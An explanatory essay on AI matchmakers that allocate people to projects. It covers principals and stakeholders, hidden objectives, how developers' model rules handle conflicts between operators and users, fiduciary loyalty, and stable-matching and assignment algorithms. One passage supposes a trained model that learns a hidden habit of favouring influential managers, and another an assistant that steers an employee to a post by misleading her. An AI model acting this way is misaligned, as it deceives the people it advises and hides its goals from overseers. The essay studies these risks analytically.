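# Whose interests an AI matchmaker serves when it allocates people to projects

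## What an AI matchmaker does and who has a stake in it

An AI matchmaker is software that assigns people to projects, tasks, papers or teams, or recommends assignments to someone who decides. Companies use matchmakers to staff projects and fill shifts, and scientific conferences use them to choose reviewers for submitted papers. Some matchmakers are short optimisation programs, and others learn from personnel records. A manager can also ask a large language model who should do what. The organisation that runs the software, the managers who receive staff and the people who get the work sometimes want different assignments.

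Suppose two engineers at a software company, Ines and Tomas, become available in the same month, and three teams each have an opening. The payments and archive teams write Java, which Ines excels at. The analytics team writes Python, which she would like to learn. The company gives each pairing of engineer and team a *match score*, here a number from 0 to 1 showing how much it expects the engineer to contribute to that team.

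| | Payments | Archive | Analytics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Tomas | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The head of payments wants Ines, because she would do the job better than Tomas. Ines wants analytics. The company prefers to put Ines in archive and Tomas in payments, because that gives it the highest total, 1.6. Any assignment that gives either Ines or the head of payments what they want totals at most 1.2. An assignment that maximises the institution's own total is a *firm-dictated assignment*.

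The numbers are fictional, but *Stable Matching on the Job?* (Cowgill, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar conflict at a Fortune 500 software company. Employees there preferred jobs that called for skills they wanted to improve, while the executives' score was higher for jobs that used skills people already had. Able workers and able managers also tended to pick each other, but the executives' total score was highest when able workers were spread more widely.

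### Four kinds of system

An *internal talent marketplace* is a website where employees look for projects or jobs inside their own company. *How to Keep Internal Talent Marketplaces Relevant as They Age*, an article from the American human resources association SHRM, reports that tens of thousands of people at the consulting firm PwC have used one to create skill profiles. The software maker Workday lets its staff spend up to half their time for as long as six months on short projects that its marketplace recommends.

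*Reviewer assignment* does a similar job for conferences, at a scale too large to handle by hand. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for computational linguistics, counted 17,087 submissions and 10,636 reviewers in a single round (*An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, 2026).

Software for *task and shift allocation* reaches many more people. In the European Union, 24% of workers have their schedules set by an algorithm and 21% have their tasks assigned by one, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), which draws on a survey of more than 70,000 workers. Surveys of employers give higher figures, partly because they count every firm that has at least one such tool. In the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 69% of managers in four European countries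 reported tools that instruct workers, a category that includes allocating schedules, activities and clients. The OECD adds that these tools need not involve AI, though a plain scheduling program can favour one party just as well.

*Language-model assistants* are harder to count. About 30% of EU workers use AI in their jobs. Among the uses, the Joint Research Centre puts planning and scheduling at 24% and writing at 65%, but it doesn't separate people who plan their own week from people who plan the work of others. Researchers are also adding language models to existing matchmakers. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes having a model rank papers against each other so that spare reviewers go to those near the line between acceptance and rejection.

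### The parts of a matchmaker

All four kinds share the same parts, although a simple system may lack some of them. The first part is *data about people and projects*. Employees and managers write profiles and job descriptions, and the software turns these into structured lists of skills and requirements. The Conference Board's *AI Can Power an Internal Talent Marketplace* explains that some commercial platforms also infer skills from unstructured data. For matching reviewers to manuscripts, *RATE* (2026) distinguishes methods that use people's declared interests, methods that compare a reviewer's profile with the manuscript's text, and methods that use citation and co-authorship networks. Information missing from the data cannot affect later steps, so if Ines has taught herself some Python at weekends but no record shows it, her score for analytics stays at 0.4.

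The *match score* is a number computed from two profiles, and someone has to decide what it measures. At the company that Cowgill and colleagues studied, technical staff predicted sales revenue, bug-free code, customer satisfaction, response times and performance reviews, among other things. They then combined the predictions into one score and adjusted the formula over several rounds of feedback from senior executives. The score therefore reflects the executives' idea of a good match, including benefits and drawbacks that the staff could not measure and so adjusted for by hand.

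*Stated preferences* are the rankings or bids people give when shown a list of options. The *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tell reviewers that their bids on papers are an important input to the matching. People often state few preferences. Participants in the software company's market ranked about a tenth of their options on average and left the rest tied for last place.

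Next, the matchmaker applies the *limits*, the rules about workload, eligibility and conflicts of interest that determine which assignments are permitted. The software company aimed to have no more than a quarter of its workers on the market at any time, and it matched engineers separately from other staff, so many pairings were impossible before anyone looked at a score. People can also use limits to influence who is matched with whom. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) warns that anyone who declares a false conflict of interest to influence reviewer assignment may have their paper rejected without review.

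The *assignment rule* combines all of this and returns a list of who goes where. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, write the classical rule for conferences as the problem of choosing $x_{p,r}$ to maximise

$$\sum_{p}\sum_{r} S_{p,r}\,x_{p,r}$$

Here $S_{p,r}$ is the match score of reviewer $r$ for paper $p$, and $x_{p,r}$ is 1 if the reviewer gets the paper and 0 otherwise. Every paper must get its required number of reviews, no reviewer may exceed a maximum load, and no reviewer may get a paper on which they have a conflict of interest. If the engineers' scores replace $S$, with one team per engineer and at most one engineer per team, the rule returns the assignment with a score of 1.6. People's preferences affect the result only if someone has built them into $S$. Other rules start from preferences. The software company used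 deferred acceptance, in which one side proposes in order of preference and the other side holds its best offer until no proposals remain.

A rule can also determine outcomes that nobody deliberately chose. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* notes that classic systems have no policy for assigning the extra reviews when a conference has more reviewers than the minimum requires. Load-balancing and match scores then determine which papers get them.

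*Display* determines what each person sees of the scores and the result, and it can come before the assignment rule as well as after it. The software company showed workers a colour-coded icon for its match score beside every possible partner while they were still ranking them. Workers knew what the icons meant and were free to ignore them, but the icons may have influenced the rankings, which would then already reflect some of the company's wishes.

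*Human overrides* turn a proposed assignment into a final one. Senior leaders can often block a match. Managers can interfere more quietly, and SHRM describes leaders who resist talent marketplaces, openly or behind the scenes, because they do not want their best people to look elsewhere. Ines's current manager is not in the table of scores but may still be able to keep her.

*Feedback* turns the results of one round into data for the next, with ratings and reviews used to revise scores. The Joint Research Centre found that some employers' systems assign tasks according to customer ratings or cancel shifts based on performance scores. If Ines spends a year in archive, her record gains a year of Java and nothing in Python, and the next round uses that record. Analysts at the software company knew that past assignments could distort their estimates in this way and used statistical methods meant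 to correct for it.

### The parties

The *institution* runs the matchmaker and answers for the overall result. Executives represent it in a company, and programme chairs do so at a conference. *Managers* want to get able people and keep them. The *assigned persons* are the workers, reviewers or collaborators whom the system places, and they care about what they will learn and how much they will have to do. Other people depend on the work but take no part in the matching, such as authors who need a competent review or the clients of the payments team.

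The *vendor* is easy to overlook because it seldom takes part in a firm's discussions about staffing. Gloat, which sells talent marketplaces, has Walmart, PepsiCo and Nestlé among its clients. Clients judge these products partly by how much they are used. The financial company Sun Life, for instance, tracks how many projects its managers post and how many applications come in. A vendor whose client counts applications gains from software that prompts more of them, whether or not the placements turn out well. The Conference Board advises buyers to investigate vendors' claims carefully.

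Research on recommender systems, the software behind product and film suggestions, uses a similar list. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) distinguishes the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers of the recommended items and the owners of the system, and also looks for other parties upstream and downstream. These categories fit matchmakers too, except that the same person can switch roles. An employee is a consumer when browsing projects and an item when a manager is browsing employees. At conferences, the same person may be an author in one pairing and a reviewer in another. ACL Rolling Review considered making authors with several submissions do more reviewing, which would have affected them in both roles.

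A *principal* is the party on whose behalf the matchmaker should act, and not everyone with a stake is one. Cowgill and colleagues treat the chief executive as the principal and both workers and managers as agents, whose cooperation the principal needs and whose aims may differ from the principal's. A company that advertises its marketplace to employees as a way to build their careers suggests to them that they are principals too.

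### Declared and hidden objectives

The *declared objective* is what the operator says the system optimises. A *hidden objective* is a goal that shapes the assignments but that the operator has not disclosed to the people affected, or is itself unaware of. Many workers do not know enough to begin telling the two apart. *Algorithmic management*, from the union federation UNI Europa, reports a survey in which 34% of respondents, most of them in computing and telecommunications, did not know whether their workplace used such tools.

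The conference formula shows where a hidden objective could be added. Cui and colleagues add terms to the sum, such as a reward when a paper's reviewers come from different regions and a penalty when they have written papers together. Programme chairs set the weight of each term and can add new ones. Published terms are part of the declared objective, but an unpublished term would affect the assignments in the same way. Suppose Ines's company quietly adds 0.5 to every score for analytics because an executive wants that team to grow. The best total is now 1.7, with Ines in analytics and Tomas in payments. Ines has got what she wanted and has no reason to suspect anything, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that there is no hidden objective.

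Somebody can choose such an objective and not disclose it. South Korea's competition regulator accused the taxi company Kakao Mobility of doing this. For about a year from March 2019, the company's app sent each call to the driver who could arrive soonest, but the regulator found an exception. If a taxi from Kakao's affiliated fleet was available within a certain time, it took priority over a closer ordinary taxi (Asia Business Daily, *'271 Billion Won Fine' Kakao Mobility Files Administrative Lawsuit*). The regulator fined Kakao 27.1 billion won, about $20 million. The Seoul High Court overturned the decision because it found it difficult to conclude that Kakao had discriminated (Chambers, *Antitrust Litigation 2025*, 2025). *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing ruling* (Lee, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the regulator had taken the case to the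 Supreme Court.

Kakao's defence suggests that an objective can also enter a system unnoticed, through a proxy measure. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility "Regret Fair Trade Commission's 'Call Steering' Judgment... Plans Administrative Lawsuit*, the company said it considered drivers' acceptance rates to stop them picking only the best fares and to improve passengers' chances of getting a taxi. It also denied secretly changing the algorithm, which it called a trade secret. If affiliated drivers accept more calls than independent ones, a rule based on acceptance favours the affiliated fleet even if its designers were thinking only of passengers. Similarly, a match score built from past sales and performance reviews can steer Ines away from Python even though no executive opposes training. Such an effect becomes deliberate once the operator discovers it and says nothing.

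A trained model can also acquire an objective that nobody wrote down. Suppose the company lets a language model propose assignments and trains it on whether managers accept them. Training strengthens whatever habits lead to acceptance. These might include looking for people with the right skills and never taking a strong engineer away from an influential manager. Both habits could raise the acceptance rate, and an operator who watches only that rate could not tell them apart. An investigator can find a proxy such as the acceptance rate by reading an ordinary formula, but can't find the model's habit by reading its parameters, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Finding it takes an *alignment audit*, an investigation of whether a model pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend.

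## Who the matchmaker works for when instructions and interests conflict

Suppose Ines's company uses a language model in its internal project marketplace. The company pays for the model and writes its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that employees normally do not see. Nobody has volunteered for the archive team, so the company adds an instruction to find someone for it. Ines then asks the model which project would suit her best.

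An honest answer to Ines depends on what she means. Her match score is highest for payments, but she would learn Python in analytics. Archive doesn't come first on either measure. The company wants her there to raise its total score, which is a good reason but has nothing to do with what suits her.

This is a case of *principal ambiguity*, in which several parties have a claim on the system and the request alone doesn't settle whom it should act for. The person with the most at stake may not be present. If the head of archive asks the model to suggest an engineer, Ines is only a profile in the data and may never learn of the exchange. If the company runs the matching as an overnight batch, no one makes a request.

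### What the model developers' rules allow

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and is used in training the model. The model should act for its principals and give weight to their instructions. Its principals are Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on the model, and the *users* who talk to it. The model should also consider the interests of people who are not principals, but it does not have to follow their instructions.

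A person's role in the conversation determines whether they are an operator, a user or a non-principal. When Ines asks the question, her company is the operator and she is the user, but when the head of archive asks, she is a non-principal. Askell and colleagues want the model to be honest and considerate towards non-principals, but in their example, a negotiation, it should not represent the other side's interests. So Ines has more protection when she asks the question herself, although either conversation could decide where she spends the next year.

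Operators generally get more trust than users. Askell and colleagues compare an operator to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency, where the agency's code of conduct comes before the owner's orders. The worker follows reasonable instructions without asking why, and the model should do the same if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt it gets. When operator and user really do want different things, the model should lean towards the operator, with exceptions. An operator may limit what the model does for users but may not turn it against them. Among other things, the model should not actively harm users, deceive them, withhold information in ways that damage their interests, or cause significant harm to third parties.

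Some protections apply by default whatever the operator writes. The model should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. It should not manipulate them through false urgency or by playing on their emotions, or facilitate illegal discrimination against them.

Under these rules, Ines's company can have the assistant describe the archive project first, emphasize its advantages and mention that the team badly needs someone. The company can also limit the assistant to discussing the archive project, but the assistant should then tell Ines that it can't compare the projects for her. The company can't have the assistant claim that the archive project suits her best when the evidence suggests otherwise.

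An instruction to leave analytics off the list is harder to judge, because missing one opening may seem a minor loss. If applications close on Friday, however, Ines could lose a year of the experience she wants. She asked for a comparison, so she will assume the shorter list is complete. Omitting analytics therefore seems to withhold information in a way that damages her interests, but a model that gives employers the benefit of the doubt might conclude otherwise.

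OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) required the model to obey users and developers unless an instruction fell into specific categories that called for refusal or a safer answer. A year later, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company put more emphasis on good judgement in situations that instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the revision, explains that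 every instruction has a level of authority and that the model should put the letter and spirit of higher-level instructions first.

Ines's employer is the developer here and outranks her, so it may direct the assistant to fill archive. The honesty value requires the model to be truthful about what it knows and does, which rules out inventing a good fit. The agency value, strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, counts against hiding analytics. Ines's question is difficult because it is less clear how much weight a value that broad should have against a developer's instruction to keep quiet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to guide a model through difficult cases.

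Both developers acknowledge that models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI measured how often its models followed the Spec before the latest revision and found 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures average over every kind of behaviour, so researchers have to run experiments in which an employer's and an employee's interests conflict to find out how often a model sides with the employer.

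The documents are compromises. A simpler position would be that the matchmaker works only for the institution, that it owes loyalty to the person it advises, or that it should favour nobody and follow published rules.

### The institution as sole principal

On the first view, the assistant works only for the company, within the law, because the company pays for it and is responsible for the result. An employment contract normally lets the employer decide who does what, so a manager who sends Ines to archive doesn't wrong her, and it would be odd if the company lost that right by using software. The view also matches common practice. Benthall and Shekman observe in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that developers mostly design AI to benefit whoever deploys it.

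If a manager orders Ines into archive, she knows what has happened and can argue, ask for something in return or start looking for another job. But if the assistant tells her that archive suits her best, she goes willingly and does none of these things. The company has then used her trust in the assistant to get something the contract did not give it.

Ines's freedom to quit, which a defender might cite, restrains her employer only in what she can observe, and she cannot leave over a conflict of interest that she doesn't know about. Even if she knew, she would not quit over a placement that set her back by two months' pay if leaving would cost her three months' pay in lost income and time spent searching. Her freedom to quit limits how badly the company can treat her, but the company may still be able to treat her quite badly.

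Consent is a better argument, but Ines agreed only that the company could assign her work. An agreement to be misled about her own career would need a separate clause, which few employers would want to put in writing.

Benthall and Shekman make a more general argument about *fiduciaries*, trusted agents such as lawyers and trustees who have a legal duty of loyalty and care towards the people they serve. When an AI system carries out a fiduciary's duties, they argue, a user's consent is not enough to fulfil them. Most people don't read the contracts they accept online, and nobody can specify in advance everything that a complex system should do. A system trained to maximise a target such as clicks can even learn to present choices in ways that elicit uninformed consent.

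This argument applies only to users who are already principals, so it doesn't show that Ines is one. Whether she is one depends on the relationship. Benthall and Shekman note that courts sometimes find fiduciary duties outside the traditional professions, for example where someone cultivates a relationship of trust, claims expertise, and advises a person who relies on the advice and trusts them completely. They take no position on which AI systems the law should treat this way, but a company that advertises its marketplace as a personal career guide does several of these things.

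The company can easily avoid the problem by having the assistant explain that it is filling vacancies for the company. Ines then knows how to weigh its recommendations and can get advice somewhere else. With that disclosure, I see little wrong with the position, at least where the law permits the assignment itself. It fails when the company wants Ines to trust the assistant as an adviser and also wants to use it as a recruiter.

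### Loyalty to the person who asks

People expect a doctor or a lawyer to put their interests first, and Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) argue in *AI loyalty* that an assistant that appears to act for them invites the same expectation. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and gives priority to the user. They want designers to remove clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn the developer money, and to show users any that remain. They also say users or auditors should be able to inspect the system's goals. Preferably, users could adjust those goals too, so that Ines could give learning more weight than existing skill.

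They doubt that disclosure is enough. If firms may keep their conflicts of interest as long as they declare them, the declarations end up in terms of use that nobody reads, or appear so often that people dismiss them without thinking. A line in the staff handbook would probably fail for the same reasons. Mentioning the archive vacancy in the answer itself, while Ines is still deciding, is more likely to make a difference.

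Loyalty is harder to arrange at work than in the consumer products that Aguirre and colleagues mainly discuss. They suggest that a provider should earn money from people's use of an assistant, for instance through subscriptions, and not from what the assistant does. But Ines's employer is the assistant's buyer, not its provider, and is paying for what the assistant does, which is to fill posts.

A loyal adviser also has to know what is good for Ines. Benthall and Shekman distinguish an *obedience* model of loyalty, in which the fiduciary follows directions, from a *best-interests* model, in which the fiduciary uses discretion on the other person's behalf. They prefer best interests for AI, because the instructions people give a complex system are always incomplete. In a workplace, though, that discretion gives the employer a way to influence the advice. A year in archive might well get Ines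 promoted sooner, and a company that wants her there will readily believe that the move is in her interest. A system that infers her tastes from her behaviour may also misread her record, concluding from years of Java work that she likes Java.

The fiduciary's duty of care offers some protection because it requires designers to inform themselves properly before they rely on a measure. Benthall and Shekman imagine a court case against an addictive social media service whose lawyers argue that engagement is a sign of users' interest. They suggest that a court that considered research on addiction and well-being could find the company negligent. A marketplace that treats every accepted placement as a good one could face a similar charge.

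None of this deals with Tomas, who can ask the same assistant the same question. Suppose he also wants to join the analytics team, which has one opening. An assistant devoted to Ines would help her get in ahead of him, then do the same for Tomas when he used it. Aguirre and colleagues discuss this difficulty using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user double-books dinner and the assistant helps by delaying the other guest's plane. They reply that a loyal assistant should reflect its user's own values, including concern for others, and that designers should set a minimum weight for other people's interests. These measures might stop the assistant from sabotaging Tomas's application, but only one of the two engineers can get the opening.

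For this reason I think advice and allocation need separate treatment. An assistant can give Ines and Tomas equally truthful accounts of analytics, but any way of filling the opening will disappoint one of them. Benthall and Shekman describe a similar division in medicine, where an AI system might serve patients' best interests but obey its operators more strictly through a second interface. A company could likewise give staff a loyal adviser and keep the allocation for itself. It would have to keep the two apart, because a fiduciary also has a duty of confidentiality. If Ines confides to the adviser that she would put up with archive rather than resign, that must not reach the people who decide where she goes.

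### A clearinghouse with published rules

If an allocation has to disappoint somebody, perhaps the matchmaker should have no favourites. It would then be a clearinghouse that collects everyone's stated preferences and applies rules that everyone can read.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, give a mathematical form to the problem of serving several people at once. An *assistance game* is a model in which a machine tries to further a person's goals but has to learn what they are, for instance from the person's behaviour. In this version there are $N$ people. The world has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, a distribution of starting states and a fixed number of steps. For a matchmaker, a state could be a list of who works where, and an action could be a transfer. A path through states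 and actions is a *trajectory*, written $\tau$. Each person $i$ has a private reward function $R_i$, which gives the value of a trajectory to that person. The machine's task is to find

$$\tau^* \in \arg\max_{\tau}\; W\big(R_1(\tau),\dots,R_N(\tau)\big)$$

where $W$ is a *welfare function* that combines everyone's rewards into one number. A utilitarian $W$ adds them up. An egalitarian $W$ takes the lowest of them, so the machine does as well as it can for whoever is worst off.

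Suppose the only open question is whether Ines goes to archive or analytics, and the two parties value the outcomes as follows.

| | Archive | Analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The company | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The utilitarian rule assigns Ines to archive, where the total is 1.1 instead of 1.0. The egalitarian rule assigns her to analytics, where the worse-off party gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. Neither rule mentions Ines or the company, but one produces the company's preferred assignment and the other produces hers, so whoever chooses $W$ is taking sides, knowingly or not. Adding the scores also assumes that a tenth of a point means the same to an engineer as to a firm.

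A supporter of the clearinghouse can concede this and still defend publishing the rule, because employees who can read it can work out whom it favours and argue for a different one. That is difficult to do with an unexplained recommendation.

People who know a rule can exploit it. Under the utilitarian rule, Ines does better by reporting 0 for archive and 1 for analytics. Analytics then wins by 1.4 to 0.8, but the true total falls from 1.1 to 1.0. If the company retaliates by reporting 1 for archive and 0 for analytics, the totals tie, and the reports still show which outcome each side prefers but no longer how strongly.

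In the model, people show their preferences through *demonstrations*, trajectories of their own that the machine observes. The machine is trying to maximise everyone's welfare, but person $i$ chooses a demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})\big)$$

Here $\tau_{-i}$ is the other people's demonstrations, $g$ is the procedure that turns all the demonstrations into the machine's trajectory, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in that procedure. The expression has no term that rewards honesty.

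Fickinger and colleagues show that a theorem the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 applies here. It covers procedures where everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Any such procedure must allow only two possible outcomes, let one person choose from a fixed menu, or pick at random between procedures of these kinds. The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences over the whole outcome. In a job market, most people care mainly about their own placement, which allows some assignment rules to make honesty safe for one side.

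The incentive to mislead depends on who else is taking part. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people who show their preferences by moving around a small grid, and a machine that then learns one set of goals from both. The second person did best by acting honestly when their tastes overlapped with the first person's, but did better by exaggerating when the first person wanted something quite different. The later paper shows that a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration against a widely used family of learning methods, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect those methods.

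Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to learn from choices that matter to people in their own right. Person $i$ then maximises

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the weight that person places on the direct consequences of the demonstration. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than $M$, and $\beta$ is greater than $M$, nobody gains by pretending. Smaller weights help too. In a vote among three people over three options, the share of possible preferences for which a voter's best choice depends on the others falls from a third to a ninth when $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1.

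Ticking a box in a marketplace requires no sacrifice, so $\beta$ is zero there. Short trial projects come closer to the remedy, because an engineer who pretends to be interested in Python has to spend three months writing it. But if the trial leads to a three-year post, the pretence may still be worthwhile. Choices also reveal only what people like best, which may not be enough. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of two people who value three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but a machine that observed only their favourites could not discover this.

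A clearinghouse also has to follow the rules it publishes, and one built on a language model is subject to several sets of rules at once. Anthropic publishes its constitution, but Askell and colleagues explain that the company may use some narrower guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them widely. The legal scholar Yuval Shany calls the constitution's treatment of these guidelines very brief and abstract (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). He also points out that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users. The employer's system prompt adds another set of rules, which Ines cannot read, so her company could publish an exemplary rule for comparing projects and then add one line about the archive to the prompt.

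## How the assignment rule favours one side or another

An assignment rule might favour one side even if the employer publishes all of it and follows it exactly. Sometimes the only cause is who makes the first offer.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cai are free to join three projects, X, Y and Z, each with one opening. Each worker ranks the projects, and the company gives every pairing of worker and project a match score from 0 to 10.

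| | Order of preference | Score for X | Score for Y | Score for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X, Y, Z | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Ben | Y, Z, X | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cai | Z, X, Y | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The project leaders rank the workers too. X's leader wants Ben most, then Cai, then Ana. Y's leader ranks them Cai, Ana, Ben, and Z's leader ranks them Ana, Ben, Cai. Every worker's favourite project has a leader who ranks that worker last.

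### Stability and the first offer

An assignment is *stable* if no worker and leader would both rather have each other than what they got. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013; first published in 1962) uses the same pattern of rankings with men and women in place of workers and leaders. Three of the six possible assignments are stable. Ana-X, Ben-Y, Cai-Z gives every worker their first choice. Ana-Y, Ben-Z, Cai-X gives everyone on both sides their second. Ana-Z, Ben-X, Cai-Y gives every worker their last choice and every leader their first.

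The software company used deferred acceptance, Gale and Shapley's procedure for finding a stable assignment from the rankings alone. If the workers propose, each applies to their favourite project first and moves down their list after every rejection. Leaders can drop the person they are holding when someone they rank higher applies, so no assignment is final until the applications stop.

In the example, when the workers propose, Ana applies to X, Ben to Y and Cai to Z. No leader has two applicants, so the procedure stops at once and every worker gets their first choice. When the leaders propose, X's leader asks Ben, Y's leader asks Cai and Z's leader asks Ana. No worker has two offers, so every leader gets their first choice and every worker gets their last. The company's total score is 18 both times, so an executive who looked only at the total would see no difference.

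The result is always stable. If Ana prefers another project to the one she got, she must have applied there earlier, and its leader must have turned her away for someone they preferred. Leaders only replace a person with someone they like more, so that leader still wouldn't want her.

When the workers propose, each of them also does at least as well as in any other stable assignment. A project is *possible* for a worker if some stable assignment puts them there. Gale and Shapley prove that no worker is ever rejected from a possible project. Suppose this did happen, and the first time was when a leader rejected Ana in favour of Ben. Ben applied to this project only after every project he liked better had rejected him. None of those was possible for him, because Ana's rejection was the first of its kind, so he likes this project at least as much as any that is possible for him. Now take a stable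 assignment that puts Ana on the project. Ben must be somewhere he likes less, and the leader prefers him to Ana. Ben and the leader would both rather work together, so the assignment is not stable, which is a contradiction.

When the workers propose, each leader gets their worst stable assignment. Suppose X's leader ends up with Ana, but another stable assignment would give that leader someone they like less. Ana would then be on a project she likes less than X, because workers get their best stable assignment when they propose. She and X's leader would both prefer to be matched with each other, so the other assignment could not be stable.

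These guarantees hold only among stable assignments. Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, gives an example in which two of the three proposers could swap partners and both gain without leaving the third worse off, though the new assignment would be unstable.

Who should propose is a value judgement. Gale and Shapley sided with applicants because they held that "the colleges exist for the students rather than the other way around". An employer might argue that projects exist for its customers, and so let the leaders propose. Ana, Ben and Cai would then all get their last choice, even though the employer could truthfully tell its staff that the system takes account of everyone's rankings and produces a stable assignment.

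### Who can safely tell the truth

Workers who propose can safely report their true rankings. No false list can get any of them a better project, whatever the others report.

Workers who wait for offers don't have this protection. Suppose the leaders propose and Ana lists only X. She refuses Z's leader, who then asks Ben. Ben already has an offer from X's leader but prefers Z, so he drops X. X's leader asks Cai, who prefers X to Y and drops Y. Y's leader asks Ana, who refuses, and then Ben, who drops Z. Z's leader asks Cai, who drops X. X's leader has only Ana left to ask, and she accepts. Every worker now has their first choice instead of the last choice they would have had if Ana had accepted Z.

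The trick is risky, because Ana would have ended up with no project if X's leader had been unwilling to take her. In *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, a study of how new American doctors get their first jobs, Roth and Peranson (1997) point out that applicants seldom know enough about other people's rankings to tell where to cut their own list.

Leaders can use the same trick when the workers propose. Roth proved that no procedure that always produces a stable assignment can make honest ranking the best choice for everyone. Even when the leaders propose, a leader with several openings can sometimes do better by ranking dishonestly. A leader whose favourites are Eve and Raj may win Raj from a rival, who then proposes to Eve and gets her. If the leader had not proposed to Raj, Eve would have stayed. An employer that needs honest rankings from its workers therefore has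 a practical reason to let the workers propose.

### Maximising the company's score

The company could also ignore the rankings and choose the assignment with the highest total score, as the classical conference rule does. Kuhn calls this the *assignment problem* in *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem*. Three workers can be assigned to three projects in only six ways, which can be checked by hand, but twenty workers can be assigned to twenty projects in about 2.4 billion billion ways.

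Kuhn's solution, also known as the Kuhn-Munkres method, avoids checking every possible assignment. It gives each worker and each project a number, chosen so that the two numbers in any pairing add up to at least that pairing's score. No assignment's total score can then exceed the sum of all these numbers, so any assignment that reaches that sum has the highest possible total.

A simple way to start is to give each worker their own highest score and each project zero. Ana gets 9 for Y, Ben 8 for X and Cai 7 for Z, so the ceiling on the total score is 24. Because these are three different projects, assigning each worker to their best one reaches the ceiling, and the search ends.

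Two workers often have their highest score on the same project. If Ben scored 9 for Y instead of 5, the ceiling would start at 25, and reaching it would require giving Y to both him and Ana. The method would then take a point from each of their budgets and add one to Y, lowering the ceiling to 24. Ben's budget of 8 would now equal his score for X, so he could take X and Ana could take Y. In larger problems the method repeats these steps until everyone has a different project. Kuhn named it after the Hungarian mathematicians whose ideas he had used. He later recounted that an essentially identical procedure was found in 2005 in the papers of Carl Jacobi, who died in 1851.

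The firm-dictated assignment in the example is therefore Ana-Y, Ben-X, Cai-Z, which scores 24, six points more than deferred acceptance produces with either side proposing. But Ben and Z's leader each get their last choice, and both would rather have each other. If they agree to work together instead, Cai and X are left to be paired. The result is Ana-Y, Ben-Z, Cai-X, which scores 17, one point less than deferred acceptance would have produced.

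How much this matters depends on whether people can make such deals. Roth reports that when regions of Britain's National Health Service set up their own clearinghouses for junior doctors, using different procedures, the unstable ones largely failed while the stable ones survived. An employer has more power than a clearinghouse to hold people to an assignment, so instability may harm it less. But managers who can delay or block a transfer can still make some arrangements of their own. At the software company, Cowgill and colleagues studied how much an employer gives up when it lets workers and managers choose.

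### Giving workers' wishes a weight

A company that wants a compromise can add the workers' wishes to the score. Let a first choice be worth 3 points, a second choice 2 and a last choice 1. The company then maximises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(S_{i,j}+w\,P_{i,j}\right)x_{i,j}$$

where $S$ and $x$ work as in the conference formula and $P_{i,j}$ is the number of points that worker $i$ gives project $j$. The weight $w$ says how many points of match score one point of satisfaction is worth. Kuhn's method needs no changes, because $S_{i,j}+wP_{i,j}$ is just another table of scores.

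The six possible assignments compare as follows, with the leaders' satisfaction on the same scale of points.

| Assignment | Match score | Workers' points | Leaders' points | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana-X, Ben-Y, Cai-Z | 18 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| Ana-Y, Ben-Z, Cai-X | 17 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Ana-Z, Ben-X, Cai-Y | 18 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Ana-Y, Ben-X, Cai-Z | 24 | 6 | 6 | No |
| Ana-X, Ben-Z, Cai-Y | 15 | 6 | 6 | No |
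| Ana-Z, Ben-Y, Cai-X | 14 | 6 | 6 | No |

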